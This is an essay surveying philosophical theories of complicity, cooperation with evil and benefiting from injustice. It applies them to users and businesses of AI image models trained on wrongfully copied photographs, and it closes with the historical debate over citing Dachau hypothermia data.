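The two sides disagree most sharply when none of these other complaints applies. For example, the developer may have closed after paying every victim in full, and the user may be running a free copy of the model, gaining nothing from it and knowing nothing about the photographs. A believer in taint would say that something is still wrong with the teapot, but it is hard to see what that could be or whom it would wrong.

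## Does using a model make a person complicit in how its data were obtained?

The person who asked for the picture of the teapot may have done something wrong even if nothing is wrong with the picture itself. DataEthics' *We Are All Complicit In Digital Theft of Copyright* (2024) makes this charge against users of ChatGPT, Gemini and similar services, but concedes that blaming them is in many ways unfair. Bowman (2026), in *Against Vibes Part 2*, agrees that something is ethically bad about the current situation but can't take seriously the usual arguments against using models, partly because the details are more complicated. One complication is that philosophers disagree about what complicity is.

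Suppose a data collector copies pictures from the internet, including some from a site where men post photographs they secretly took of women on beaches. The collector sells the pictures to AI developers and adds more every year. One developer knew about the site when it ordered the latest update. Another bought the existing collection without asking where the pictures came from. A greeting-card company pays the second developer to use its model in a card-making service. A casual user pays the card company a small sum for a birthday card with a teapot on it.

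In this case the collector does the copying, so the other four could at most be complicit in it. A developer that scrapes the site itself does its own copying, so it can be at fault without being complicit in someone else's act.

### Joining in or contributing

When Allied aircraft bombed Dresden in February 1945, so many crews took part that the firestorm would have happened even if any one of them had stayed behind. Yet at least some of the airmen seem responsible. In *Complicitous Accountability*, Kutz (2000) holds each of them accountable because each intentionally took part in the raid. Each had what Kutz calls a participatory intention, which is an intention to do one's part in something a group does together. A navigator who plots the course to Dresden has such an intention, but a farmer who sells eggs to the air base probably doesn't.

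Kutz holds that taking part makes someone accountable in some form, but that the appropriate response also depends on the relationship between the people involved. A survivor of the fire, for example, may have grounds for anger that an onlooker lacks.

Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, start from contribution instead. They think that someone who knowingly contributes to another person's wrong can be complicit without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose or joining in. A shopkeeper who sells the collector hard drives, knowing what they are for, could therefore be complicit. Lepora and Goodin then make the degree of blame depend on four things:

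- how bad the main wrong is;
- how far the contributor is responsible for having contributed;
- how much the act contributed, or might have contributed;
- how far the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purposes.

Lepora and Goodin use centrality as one measure of the size of a contribution. They consider all the ways the wrong could come about and add up the probabilities of those in which the contribution is essential. Suppose there is a 60% chance that investors will pay for the collector's next update, a 30% chance that one large client will, and a 10% chance that the client and a bank will pay for it together. The client's money is essential in the last two cases, so its centrality is 40%, while the price of one birthday card would be essential in almost no case.

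In *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, Sartorio challenges the common assumption that one person can be more of a cause of something than another. The assumption matters in the ethics of war, where some theorists argue that civilians should be protected because they contribute very little to an unjust war. If Sartorio is right, the size of a contribution must mean something other than a degree of causation. Centrality may survive the objection, since it measures how often an act would be needed and doesn't require causation to come in degrees.

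The two theories disagree about whether a person can be complicit without affecting anything. Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, argues that this is impossible because accomplices make a difference to the world through their effect on what someone else does. *Co-responsibility and Causal Involvement* adds that without a causal condition, we could not identify which acts are morally relevant to a harm. This position is tested by an old American case in which the Skelton brothers set out to kill a man named Ross, and their brother-in-law, Tally, told a telegraph operator not to deliver a warning. The brothers killed Ross, and the court held Tally responsible even though nobody could show that Ross would have acted on the warning. Lepora and Goodin can easily explain this verdict because they count what an act might have contributed. To explain it, a stricter causal theory has to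 treat the loss of a chance as a contribution to the death.

The theories also treat shopping differently. Katz, writing in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, finds it difficult to see buying from a company that does wrong as joining in with the company or its other customers. This seems right about the birthday card, since the buyer wants a picture of a teapot and isn't trying to take part in anyone's project of collecting photographs. If the buyer is complicit at all, it is probably because the money contributes to wrongdoing.

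### Formal and material cooperation

Catholic theologians have long discussed similar cases under the heading of cooperation with evil. Kaveny (2000), in *Appropriation of Evil*, explains the distinction between formal and material cooperation. Someone cooperates formally by intending the other person's wrong, whether as an end or as a means, and this is never permissible. Someone cooperates materially by helping without intending the wrong, like a taxi driver who takes a customer to an address he knows to be a brothel, and this is sometimes permissible.

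Those details include how far the two people's actions overlap, how close they are in time, place and causation, and whether the wrongdoer could manage without the help. They also include how bad the wrong is and what the helper would lose by refusing. Another is "scandal", which in theology means making people who see the act more likely to do wrong themselves.

In 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned the view that a servant may hold a ladder or open a window for a master who is going to commit rape. Kaveny points out that nothing in the case suggests the servant could have prevented the rape by refusing. Catholic moral tradition can also permit help in some cases where refusing would have stopped the wrong. So whether refusing would prevent the wrong is relevant but not decisive.

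This improves on a simple test of complicity because it allows someone to be involved in a wrong and still be justified. A hospital might be justified in using a model with a bad history to read scans if no other model were nearly as accurate. The person who wanted a teapot on a card has a weaker case, because they could have used a photograph. But the categories suit a servant on a ladder better than a customer at the end of a long supply chain. Kaveny later argued that "cooperation with evil" is not enough to deal with shops that sell goods made in sweatshops, and her argument prompted a discussion in *America* magazine that included Cahill, Coleman and Fullam. *Cooperation with Evil Reconsidered* proposes keeping the older writers' tolerance of material cooperation while calling for concrete steps to reduce the suffering. A user might meet that demand by pressing a developer to remove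 the photographs from the training data, while still using the model.

### Wrongs that are already over

A man named Larkin overheard some men at a party in New Zealand discussing a burglary at a liquor store. Without telling them, he went to keep watch outside the store, but the burglary was over by the time he arrived. The appeal court decided that he could not be an accomplice, because nobody can assist an act that is already complete. It convicted him as an accessory after the fact instead.

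Most users of a model arrive even later than Larkin did. The collector copied the beach photographs years before anyone asked for a teapot, so nothing a user does now, including paying for the card, can have helped cause the copying. The collector may, however, have copied the photographs in the hope that someone would eventually pay. The timing objection is correct about the completed act, so people who think users are complicit have to connect them to something other than that act.

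Using a model may make a person complicit in future data collection. A developer that earns money from a model has a reason to obtain more data of the same kind, and paying users contribute to that income. *Scraping for Me Not for Thee*, by the American privacy organisation EPIC, says that OpenAI and many of its competitors have built their models partly by scraping the internet, and still do, typically without permission from the people concerned. The objection that the data were taken before the person used the model doesn't protect someone who pays for a practice that continues like this, though it does protect someone who runs a free copy of a model whose developer has closed.

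Users can also encourage a developer without paying. A well-known illustrator who praises a model in public may make the developer less worried about how it obtained its training pictures, though a private request for a teapot picture encourages almost nobody. Whether such encouragement amounts to complicity depends on the theory. Kaveny discusses a worker who accepts a promotion that is available only because the employer unfairly fired a colleague. Her acceptance might help the employer explain away the injustice and so make it easier to fire someone else in the same way. Kaveny doesn't count this as cooperation, because the employer doesn't use the acceptance to carry out another unfair dismissal. It seems to count as complicity under Lepora and Goodin's theory, provided that the worker knows about the effect and that it contributes to a later wrong.

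Ratification means approving an act after someone else has done it. In 2002 US government lawyers wrote memoranda defending harsh interrogation methods, some of which interrogators may already have used. The lawyers could not have caused the earlier interrogations, but they assured officials that it was safe to continue. That is a good reason to blame the lawyers, though much of the blame is for what happened next. A company could ratify the collector's conduct by announcing that it was right to take the beach photographs, but a person does not express that opinion by ordering a birthday card.

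Finally, the wrong may be continuing. If the collector still offers the beach photographs for download, it exposes the women again each time it supplies the photographs to a new customer, and a developer who pays for the service contributes to a present wrong. This differs from a past wrong that still hurts. An assault that breaks someone's leg is over in a minute, even if the leg aches for years. Similarly, a woman's distress at learning about the photograph is a lasting effect of the copying, and a later user of the model doesn't contribute to the copying merely because she is still distressed.

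### Using what a wrong produced

Some people will accept all of this and still be uneasy about using a model whose data came from a wrong that is already over. Gardner gives the example of a country that uses slave labour to build its roads and ports. Multinational companies that increase their profits by using this cheap infrastructure are arguably doing wrong, but Gardner warns that it can be misleading to think of this as a kind of complicity. Whether the companies owe the slaves anything is a separate question.

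The companies are doing what Kaveny calls appropriation of evil. In appropriation, someone else's wrong helps me to do something that may itself be worthwhile, whereas in cooperation my act helps someone else to do wrong. One of Kaveny's examples of appropriation is buying a dress from a discount shop when there is reason to believe that it is cheap because a manufacturer exploited poor children. Some acts are both. If a husband steals rare medicine for his sick wife, she makes use of the theft by taking it and may also encourage him to steal again.

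Since an appropriator may have no effect on the original wrong, Kaveny is concerned with the danger to the appropriator's own character. The most serious danger is again ratification, in which people who use the result adopt the wrongdoer's act as their own, as if they had got someone else to do it for them. Kaveny regards this as the counterpart of formal cooperation and equally impermissible. Two lesser dangers are "seepage", in which a person gradually comes to think better of the wrong because it is useful, and self-deception about motives. Suppose a wounded soldier escapes by following a comrade who clears the way by breaking the laws of war. If the comrade had doubts and asked for advice, the soldier would find it very hard to tell him to stop.

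A magazine that has dismissed its illustrators and depends on an image generator may have a stake in unauthorised copying. Its editor can sincerely condemn the copying and still hope that the campaign against it fails. Relying on a model might plausibly be wrong because it affects the user's character in this way, even when it doesn't change how anyone collects data. This objection is much weaker for a single image of a teapot, which is unlikely to alter anyone's character.

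Kaveny suggests several questions for judging an appropriation, including whether the person uses what the wrongdoer was trying to produce or only a by-product, and whether the two have the same purpose. The men on the beach took photographs to look at or share, so training a model on the pictures is remote from the men's purpose. The collector copied the photographs so that developers could train models on them. On this view, a developer is much closer to the collector's wrong than to the voyeurs', although both wrongs involved the same pictures.

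A weakness of the theory, however, is that two people who use the same model in the same way may not be equally at fault. If appropriation is wrong because of its effects on character, a user who constantly worries about self-deception may be less blameworthy than one with a clear conscience, even though the women in the photographs have no reason to care which of them is using the model.

### Whether one user makes a difference

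The reply about future demand assumes that one customer can affect what a developer does, which seems doubtful when the developer has millions of customers. In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Shelly Kagan answers a similar worry about buying meat. In his example, a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25, so most sales have no effect, but every 25th prompts a new order. A shopper who doesn't know the count has a 1 in 25 chance of causing the butcher to order 25 more chickens. The expected effect is the same as if each purchase caused one chicken to be raised and killed.

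The same calculation is possible for a model:

expected number of people wronged = chance that one subscription is decisive × number of people wronged by another round of collection

Suppose a developer pays for another round of data collection each time it gains 100,000 subscribers, and each round copies pictures from 5 million new people without their consent. A new subscriber who doesn't know the current total has a 1 in 100,000 chance of triggering the next round. The expected number of people whose pictures are copied because of that subscription is therefore 5 million divided by 100,000, or 50. The figures are invented, but they show why a tiny chance of making a difference is no excuse when the difference would be large enough.

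Mark Budolfson objects that real supply chains have slack. Shops throw away unsold meat, and farmers don't adjust their plans to small changes in sales, so one shopper's chance of being decisive may be far lower than Kagan's calculation suggests. Suppose the developer has about a million subscribers and would cancel its next round only if the number fell below 500,000. Assume a 1 in 1,000 chance that the total ends up between 400,000 and 600,000, with every number in that range equally likely. One subscription then has a 1 in 200 million chance of being decisive, and the expected number of people wronged falls from 50 to 0.025.

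The result therefore depends on how the developer makes decisions, which users rarely know, and on which wrong they are worried about. If only 250 of the 5 million people appear in secretly taken photographs, the expected number of people wronged in that way is 0.0025 on the first set of assumptions and about 0.000001 on the second. Users who pay nothing may cost the developer money, but they may also make it more attractive to investors.

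Julia Nefsky replies to Kagan that some collective harms may have no threshold, meaning that things get gradually worse without any single act making them worse. This matters less for data collection, because a developer either buys another collection or doesn't. Nefsky also argues that an act can help bring about an outcome without making a difference to it, as long as the outcome might still fail to occur because too few people act. On this view, someone who cancels a subscription could help end the collection of voyeuristic pictures even if the cancellation was not decisive. This is a strong reason to join a boycott that might succeed, but a poor reason for a lone user to give up a model when nobody else is likely to do so.

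de Fine Licht applies these arguments to universities deciding whether students may use generative AI. The companies would build their models whatever a single university did, so the university's policy has little effect on the workers who label data. But universities are valuable customers and train many of the people whom AI companies want to hire, and several of them acting together might win better conditions. de Fine Licht concludes that universities plausibly have a responsibility to work against exploitation, though not strong grounds to forbid the tools. The conclusion would presumably carry over to data collection.

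A critic may reply that a university shouldn't take part in exploitation, even if its participation has no effect. de Fine Licht answers that computers also contain materials mined in bad conditions. A university that consistently refused to take part in such wrongs would have to give up its computers too, which would be absurd. This answer works against an absolute rule, but it is less convincing against the older distinction between formal and material cooperation, which already takes account of what someone would lose by refusing. A university can hardly operate without computers, but it could easily do without one particular image generator.

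### Four agents compared

Every theory gives grounds for calling the developer that knew about the beach photographs complicit. By ordering the update, it took part in the collection and contributed substantially to it. Whether it cooperated formally depends on what it intended. Kaveny argues that scientists who use tissue from abortions don't intend the abortions if they have no influence over them, but that a contract requiring a clinic to supply a certain number of fetal remains each year might change this. By the same reasoning, a developer that orders pictures from the site intends the copying, though not the secret photography that came before it. It also ratifies the collector's act by adopting it for the collector's own purpose.

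The developer who did not check bought a finished collection and so did not contribute to making it, though its payment may help finance the next one. It can't have knowingly contributed to a wrong it knew nothing about, but it could have found the photographs by looking through a sample. Kutz gives particular attention to people who fail or refuse to see how their actions contribute to a collective harm. A company whose business is training models on pictures has little excuse for not looking, and if it avoided asking because it suspected the answer, it was deceiving itself in the way Kaveny describes.

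The card company is a customer of this developer and takes no part in collecting data. Its fees may help fund further collection, especially if it is a large client, and its own business depends on the resulting model. It is also better placed than its own customers to question the developer, because it can refuse to sign a contract until it gets answers.

The casual user knows very little. Earp, Yuan and colleagues (2025) describe a related difficulty in research, which they call the provenance problem. They ask whether it is plagiarism if a scientist drafts a paper with ChatGPT and it repeats an idea from an obscure 1975 article the scientist has never heard of. One could reasonably say that the scientist should credit the earlier author once the source comes to light. It would be harsh to call the scientist an accomplice in whatever the developer did to obtain the article, and harsher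 still to call the person with the birthday card one.

| | Joining in | Knowing contribution | Cooperation | Appropriation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer who knew | Complicit | Complicit to a high degree | Formal, never permissible | Ratifies the wrong |
| Developer who did not check | Complicit if buying counts as joining in | Depends on whether avoidable ignorance excuses | Material, hard to justify | Uses the result, with a risk of self-deception |
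| Business that builds on the model | Probably not complicit | Complicit if it knows and its fees pay for more | Material and remote, needs a good reason | Uses the result, with a risk of dependence |
| Casual user | Not complicit | Barely complicit, if at all | Very remote, usually permissible | Slight |

The theories agree about the top and bottom of the table and disagree most about the middle, where many companies that sell AI products probably belong. For these companies, contribution seems a better guide to complicity than joining in. If complicity required joining in, a company could avoid all responsibility by remaining a customer, no matter how much money it sent to the collector or how much it knew.

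A company's position can also change while it goes on doing the same thing. Suppose a newspaper reports that the model's training data included the beach photographs and that the collector is about to visit the site again. The card company's past payments are still contributions made in ignorance. But if it pays the next invoice without asking the developer to leave the site out, it knowingly contributes to a wrong that it may still be able to help prevent.

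## Is it wrong to benefit from a wrong that someone else did?

If the card company cancels its subscription as soon as it reads the newspaper report, it no longer contributes to any collection of data. But it still has the money it saved by using the model, partly because nobody had paid for the training pictures. Many philosophers think that even an innocent beneficiary can owe something to the victims of a wrong, a view called the beneficiary pays principle. Its defenders disagree about how much a beneficiary owes and to whom, and its critics doubt that benefiting matters at all.

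### An island and a driveway

Butt (2007), in *On Benefiting from Injustice*, imagines four people who each farm a quarter of an island. Each needs 200 kilos of a root crop a year to survive. One works from dawn to dusk and grows 700 kilos, and the others grow just enough. Then one of those three secretly tries to divert an underground river towards her own land, but she gets the engineering wrong. She and one neighbour end up with no crop, while another neighbour gets extra water and unexpectedly harvests 400 kilos. The culprit dies, and the ruined neighbour will starve unless someone hands over 200 kilos. The hard worker has the most to spare, but Butt thinks the food should come from the neighbour who got the extra water, since he gained from the same act that ruined the victim.

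A second case, which Butt takes from the philosopher Robert Fullinwider, involves no emergency. Your neighbour pays a firm to resurface his driveway, but his enemy swaps the instructions so that the workers resurface yours. Fullinwider thinks you owe nothing, since you never asked for the work. Butt replies that the example misleadingly implies that you must pay either the full price, say £500, or nothing. If you would happily have paid £200 for the new surface, you can give your neighbour £200 and be no worse off than if the enemy had not interfered.

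Compensating the victim must therefore not leave the beneficiary worse off than if the wrong had never happened. The wrongdoer should normally pay first, and the beneficiary may owe nothing if the wrongdoer compensates the victim in full.

Butt's main argument for the principle is about consistency. If we condemn an act as unjust but won't help to undo its effects because we gained from them, "the refusal undermines the condemnation". Suppose someone's enemy interferes with a will so that a stranger inherits the family estate, and the stranger condemns this but keeps the estate. Butt calls this a conceptual error, which seems too strong, because a greedy person can sincerely think a theft was wrong and still keep what was stolen. Parr (2016), in *The Moral Taintedness of Benefiting from Injustice*, prefers a moral version of the argument, on which keeping the estate may be coherent but is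 still wrong.

Butt also thinks that beneficiaries stay innocent only for a short time. Once they can see that nobody else will compensate the victim, keeping the money becomes a wrong of their own.

### When nobody can give the benefit back

In *Benefiting from the Wrong-doing of Others*, Goodin and Barry (2014) ask what to do about benefits that can't be returned. In their example, you discover at 50 that your late father bribed an official to get you into Harvard. The next person on the waiting list became a car mechanic, spent time in jail and was generally unhappy. You can't hand over your education, so Goodin and Barry say you should give up what it was worth to you in money. They call this disgorging the benefit.

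Two variations show how Goodin and Barry's view differs from Butt's. In one, a fire has destroyed the waiting list, and you know only that the victim was among 1,000 rejected applicants. They think you should still give up the money, even though it is unclear who should get it. In the other, ten students got in through bribes and the university rejected only one applicant. One student's payment would be enough to compensate the victim, but they think all ten should give up what they gained. They find keeping the gain objectionable in itself, whether or not anyone still needs compensation.

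In *Disgorging the Fruits of Historical Wrongdoing*, Goodin (2013) recommends disgorgement partly because it requires less information than other responses to old wrongs. That makes it easier to apply to training data, since nobody can list all the people whose work went into a large model.

Goodin and Barry don't count gains that are only incidental to a wrong. An illustrator who meets her husband at a protest against scraping, for instance, owes the other protesters nothing for her happy marriage.

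### Parr's two moves

In Parr's central case, a wrongdoer embezzles money from a victim's bank account and puts it into the account of a recipient, who knows nothing about it and spends it on a circus ticket. The wrongdoer disappears. Parr uses the name "Connection Account" for the view, which he finds in Butt, that the recipient has a debt to this particular victim. Its size is

debt = the smaller of (recipient's gain, victim's uncompensated loss)

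If the ticket was worth £30 to the recipient and the victim lost £50, the recipient owes the victim £30. If the wrongdoer has already repaid all but £10 of the loss, the recipient owes £10.

Parr first argues that the Connection Account is unfair to other victims. Suppose the wrongdoer takes equal sums from two people, gives half of the total to the recipient and spends the rest on wine. While nobody knows whose money went where, the recipient should treat the two victims alike. Then bank records show that the recipient got the first victim's money and that the second victim's money was spent on the wine. According to the Connection Account, the first victim now has absolute priority. Parr objects that the second victim suffered the same wrong and loses out only because of how the wrongdoer happened to spend the money. The unfairness is worse if the second victim lost more.

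One reply is that the recipient is holding the first victim's property. If a thief steals a Picasso and a Miró from different owners, gives away the Picasso and destroys the Miró, the Picasso should surely go back to its owner. Parr points out that the owner would have the same right if the wind had carried the painting off, so the example doesn't show that benefiting from injustice matters. The example also doesn't help with the Harvard case, where there is nothing to return.

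Another reply is that everyone, including the first victim, has a general duty to help the second. Parr answers that both victims would then end up with the same amount, so the special debt to the first would make no difference. That conclusion may not follow, because even if the totals are equal, it can matter who has to pay first.

Parr then proposes the Moral Taintedness Account, starting with a case where the wrongdoer repents and repays the victim out of other funds. Nobody needs compensation, but the recipient still has the circus ticket. Parr thinks there is still a special reason to give up the benefit, and uses a comparison to identify it. One person was born with two eyes. Another was born with one, and her parents stole a second for her from a stranger. Either could painlessly give an eye to a blind person, but there is only enough money for one operation, and Parr would transfer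 the stolen eye.

Discouraging theft is part of the explanation, but Parr thinks our reaction would be the same even if taking the eye back discouraged nobody. The deeper reason is that the parents intended their daughter to have it. For Parr, a good is morally tainted when the recipient has it because the wrongdoer intended that, and giving it up keeps an immoral plan from succeeding. However, the example doesn't fully separate intention from ownership, because the eye belonged to someone else. Perhaps we would take it from the daughter simply because it was never hers, which is the property argument again.

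The account also changes who should get the money. Parr would give priority to victims of injustice in general and to those who have suffered most, with no extra priority for the victim of the wrong that produced the gain.

Parr adds a proviso that there is no duty to avoid the benefit if the only way to do so is to burn the goods, because nobody else can use them. This protects the account from a common objection to egalitarians, that they must approve of making some people worse off without helping anyone. The proviso is sensible, but it fits awkwardly with the rest of the theory, because burning the goods would frustrate the wrongdoer's plan just as well as giving them away. If that isn't a good enough reason to burn them, frustrating bad plans can't be very important on its own.

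For Parr, whether a thing is tainted depends on who has it and what the wrongdoer intended, though the word may suggest otherwise. Unterreiner (2019), in *The Paradox of the Benefiting Samaritan*, objects that this leaves out too many cases. A clothing manufacturer that exploits its workers wants profits, and the low prices shoppers enjoy are a side effect. An AI developer is perhaps a harder case, since it wants its customers to save money so that they keep paying. But the men who secretly photographed women on beaches never intended a card company to benefit. On Parr's account, the company's savings might be tainted by the copying of the photographs but not by the taking of them.

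### Benefits that someone could have refused

The circus-goer had no chance to refuse the money, but a company usually chooses its suppliers. Unterreiner describes an argument by the philosopher Avia Pasternak about a company that buys from a factory while knowing that the factory's bosses violate the workers' rights. If the factory can't pay the workers all the compensation they are due, Pasternak thinks the company can be required to pay them more than it gained from the deal. The company can owe more than an innocent beneficiary, who only has to give up the gain, because it did wrong by accepting the gain voluntarily.

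Goodin and Pasternak extend this in *Intending to benefit from wrongdoing* (2016), arguing that people who can't avoid benefiting from a wrong may still do wrong if they intend, in certain ways, to profit from it.

Unterreiner agrees that voluntary beneficiaries often owe more but thinks voluntariness is not enough. Newspapers that oppose an unjust president may gain readers because of him, and their owners could have chosen another business, but it would be odd to fine them. Unterreiner suggests that people do wrong when they voluntarily accept the benefit and mainly want to use the injustice for their own advantage. This seems right for AI too. A lawyer who represents illustrators against developers earns fees because of scraping, but is hardly in the same position as a company that chose an unlicensed model because it was cheaper.

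### Why pay this victim rather than another?

Duus-Otterström (2016), in *Benefiting from injustice and the common-source problem*, defends the link that Parr rejects. Suppose Ada steals $100 from Bob and gives it to Clare, who is innocent, and someone else robs David of $100. If Clare gives up the money, Parr would have her split it between Bob and David or toss a coin. Duus-Otterström replies that if Ada wanted to hurt Bob as well as help Clare, giving the money to David lets half of Ada's plan succeed, so Parr's own concern with defeating bad plans is a reason to give it to Bob.

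This argument works only if the wrongdoer wanted the victim to lose, and a developer that copies drawings probably doesn't care whether the illustrators get poorer. Duus-Otterström's other argument is more useful here. In its example, a bribe means that Sam gets a job that would have gone to Adam, and Sam would otherwise have earned 20% less. Adam never owned the extra 20%, but he would have had it without the bribe. Duus-Otterström calls handing such money to the victim weak restitution, and thinks it explains why shoppers might owe something to underpaid sweatshop workers. The argument would support a claim by illustrators who would otherwise have received licence fees. It is much weaker if the developer would otherwise have used pictures that were out of copyright, because the illustrators would have received nothing anyway.

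Duus-Otterström claims only that there is some reason to favour the victim of the same wrong. That reason might be only strong enough to break ties.

### Four critics

Robert Huseby, whom Parr quotes, thinks that a causal link between a beneficiary and a victim gives the beneficiary only "a quite superficial reason" to compensate the victim. Knight (2013), in *Benefiting from Injustice and Brute Luck*, offers a rival explanation of the usual examples. Luck egalitarians hold that it is unjust for some people to be worse off than others because of luck they did nothing to bring about. The farmer with the extra water was lucky and the ruined one was unlucky, so luck egalitarians can also say that the lucky farmer should help the ruined one.

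To show how the theories differ, Knight adds two characters. One is as well off as the beneficiary, but because of natural talent, and the other is as badly off as the victim, but because of natural misfortune. The beneficiary pays principle doesn't apply to either. Knight thinks this makes the principle harder to justify, since the talented person has done no more than the beneficiary to deserve an advantage, and the unfortunate person needs help as much as the victim does. Its defenders can reply that it was never meant to cover every duty to help people.

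Barry and Wiens accept that beneficiaries can owe victims something but deny that benefiting is the reason. They think an innocent beneficiary owes the victim something only if keeping the benefit sustains the harm. This happens when the beneficiary has something to which the victim has an unsatisfied claim, or gains from a practice that violates the victim's claims. In one of their cases, a thief sells John's car and gives the proceeds to Susan. John then finds the thief, who compensates him in full. Barry and Wiens conclude that Susan owes John nothing and suspect that she has no general duty to give up the money either. Parr's case of the repentant embezzler is almost identical, but Parr reaches the opposite verdict. Anyone who thinks Susan can keep the money should probably reject Parr's theory.

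Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen objects that the usual arguments also imply a duty that victims don't have. According to Aarhus University's summary of *The Benefits of Injustice and Its Correction* (2022), he argues that each of the four best explanations of the duty not to benefit innocently from injustice also implies that victims have a duty to accept repayment. An illustrator who wants nothing to do with AI surely has no duty to cash a cheque from the card company. But if keeping the gain undermines the company's condemnation of the copying, sending back the cheque would seem to undermine hers.

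This is a serious problem for Butt's argument from consistency, and perhaps for any theory that values undoing the effects of injustice for its own sake. The problem seems less serious if the company's debt rests on the illustrator's claim, as Barry and Wiens think, because people can usually waive their claims.

### The card company's debt

The following figures are invented. The card company saves £100,000 by using an image generator instead of buying illustrations. The developer copied drawings from 1,000 illustrators without permission. Without those drawings the model would have been worse and the company would have saved only £20,000, so £80,000 of the saving depends on them. A fair licence fee would have been £50 per illustrator, or £50,000 in total.

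A second developer copied pictures from 1,000 photographers, who should have received £100 each, but its model failed and nobody gained anything. Both developers have closed and left no money. Assume that the copying was wrong in both cases, that the card company was the first developer's only customer, and that it knew nothing about the copying at the time.

| Account | Amount | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
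| Butt | £50,000 | The illustrators |
| Goodin and Barry | £80,000 | The illustrators get £50,000 and the rest goes to another suitable use |
| Parr | £80,000, if the developer intended customers to gain | Both groups, with priority for the photographers |
| Pasternak, if the company knew and could have refused | Possibly more than £80,000 | The illustrators |
| Barry and Wiens | Up to £50,000 | The illustrators, while their claims remain unsatisfied |
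| Knight | Depends on how well off the company's owners are | Anyone badly off through bad luck |

Parr doesn't give a formula for dividing the money. If the two groups shared it in proportion to their losses, the photographers would get about £53,000 and the illustrators about £27,000. Duus-Otterström would add a reason to pay the illustrators first, though the photographers' larger losses might outweigh it.

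The accounts disagree further if the developer compensates the illustrators before it closes, much as Anthropic agreed to pay authors over pirated books. According to Butt, and to Barry and Wiens, the company then owes nothing. Goodin and Barry would still want it to give up £80,000, and so would Parr.

It may be impossible in practice to work out the £80,000, because that would mean retraining the model without the drawings. Goodin and Barry suggest giving up a share of the benefit that reflects the probability that it came from a wrong. If there is a 30% chance that a bribe secured an education worth $100,000, the graduate should give up $30,000. If the card company thinks there is a 60% chance that £80,000 of its saving depended on the drawings and a 40% chance that none of it did, it should give up £48,000.

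A real developer would also have many customers, and nobody could say which illustrator's work had improved which company's cards. Goodin and Barry consider ten students who got in through bribes and ten applicants who lost their places, with no record of who displaced whom. The students can put their payments into a common fund for all ten victims. Customers of an AI developer could likewise pay into a common fund for the illustrators.

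The company might repeat the developer's excuse that any one illustrator's drawings made almost no difference. Barry and Wiens describe a similar case, in which a law firm makes it harder for women to win promotion. Perhaps no individual woman can show that she would have got a particular job, but the men who were promoted still benefited from a practice that wronged the women. The illustrators can likewise complain about the practice of copying without permission, even if none of them can identify her share of the £80,000.

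The company's own designers may also have improved the pictures. Goodin and Barry accept that people can sometimes keep a wrongful gain they can't separate from what is rightfully theirs. They think this excuse is usually weaker when the beneficiary only has to pay money.

Finally, the company may say that it would have prospered anyway. If it means that its cards sold well for other reasons, that is irrelevant, because it still saved the £80,000. But if an equally good model, trained entirely on licensed pictures, had been available at the same price, the company could have saved £100,000 without anyone copying anything. By Butt's measure, it would then have gained nothing from the wrong and would owe nothing.

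Barry and Wiens disagree. If a third party's bribe wins a firm a government contract, they think the firm must at least accept a new round of bidding, even if it would have won without the bribe. Duus-Otterström mentions a different measure of benefit, under which someone benefits whenever they now have something the wrong produced. That measure seems better here, because on Butt's measure the company would owe least when it had a fair alternative that was just as good. The other measure does not by itself produce a figure, but the £50,000 in unpaid licence fees would be a reasonable one.

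### What the theories condemn

None of these theories implies that anything is wrong with the picture on the birthday card. Butt objects to leaving the victims uncompensated, as do Barry and Wiens. Goodin and Barry also object to keeping the gain, as does Parr when the wrongdoer intended that gain. Pasternak also objects to knowingly accepting the benefit. A company that had paid its debt in full could therefore keep selling the cards it had already printed, unless there was some other reason to stop.

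Destroying the cards would be a poor substitute for paying the illustrators, because they would get nothing from it. Under Parr's proviso about waste, nobody has to destroy a benefit that can't be passed on. The same applies to the person who bought a card. Their gain from the copying may be a few pence, which they could in principle pay into a fund for the illustrators.

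## What did earlier disputes over data from unethical research conclude?

Paying into a fund makes sense when the victims can receive the money. Doctors have had to decide what to do with results from experiments that killed people, where the main benefit is knowledge that might save others. The best-known dispute is over research at the Dachau concentration camp.

### Ice water at Dachau

During the Second World War, German pilots who came down in the North Sea often died of cold. The air force wanted to know how long pilots could survive in the water and how best to warm them up. Doctors at Dachau kept prisoners in tanks of icy water for hours or made them stand naked in freezing weather, then tried to revive some of them with hot baths or other people's body heat. The doctors used 300 to 400 prisoners and killed about 80, according to *How Should We Regard Information Gathered in Nazi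 Experiments?* (Caplan, 2021).

American troops later found the records in a cave. Leo Alexander, an army doctor, summarised them in a report that became evidence at Nuremberg, and researchers studying body temperature and heart surgery went on to cite the results. In 1984 the journalist Kristine Moe asked scientists and ethicists whether this was right. She concluded that researchers could use the results if the data were clearly valid, there was no other source, and anyone citing them acknowledged the horror behind them. *Should the Nazi Research Data Be Cited?* (2012), a blog post named after her article, quotes the Canadian hypothermia researcher John Hayward, who didn't want to use the data but said that "there is no other and will be no other in an ethical world".

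Robert Pozos, a physiologist at the University of Minnesota, had the same difficulty. He cooled consenting volunteers but had to stop well before lethal temperatures. He thought the Dachau results could help doctors revive people who fall off boats into cold water. In 1988 he asked Caplan, who taught medical ethics at the university, about using the results, and the two organised a conference on the subject. The *New England Journal of Medicine* rejected Pozos's proposal to publish the data openly, according to The Conversation.

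### Were the results any good?

In 1990 the same journal published the surgeon Robert Berger's review of the experiments. Mydske and Thomassen (2020), in *Is prehospital use of active external warming dangerous for patients*, quote his findings that the experiments had no orderly protocol, that their methods were inadequate, that there was evidence of falsified data, and that the reported facts did not support many of the conclusions. The prisoners were also emaciated, so they may have cooled differently from a well-fed pilot.

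In *Nazi Hypothermia Research*, Pozos replies that Sigmund Rascher, the doctor Berger most distrusted, worked with better-trained scientists. The results for prisoners who survived also resembled data on American pilots rescued from cold water. Later experiments on volunteers confirmed that another person's body heat is a poor way to warm someone, and that moderate drinking doesn't change how fast people cool.

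Two of the first experts to read the records changed their minds in opposite directions. Alexander praised the Dachau report as objective and accurate but later judged the results undependable, according to the American television series NOVA. Andrew Ivy, who assessed the experiments for the Nuremberg trials, first wrote that they had added nothing significant to medical knowledge, but in 1954 he told a colleague that they had produced "some very worthwhile results".

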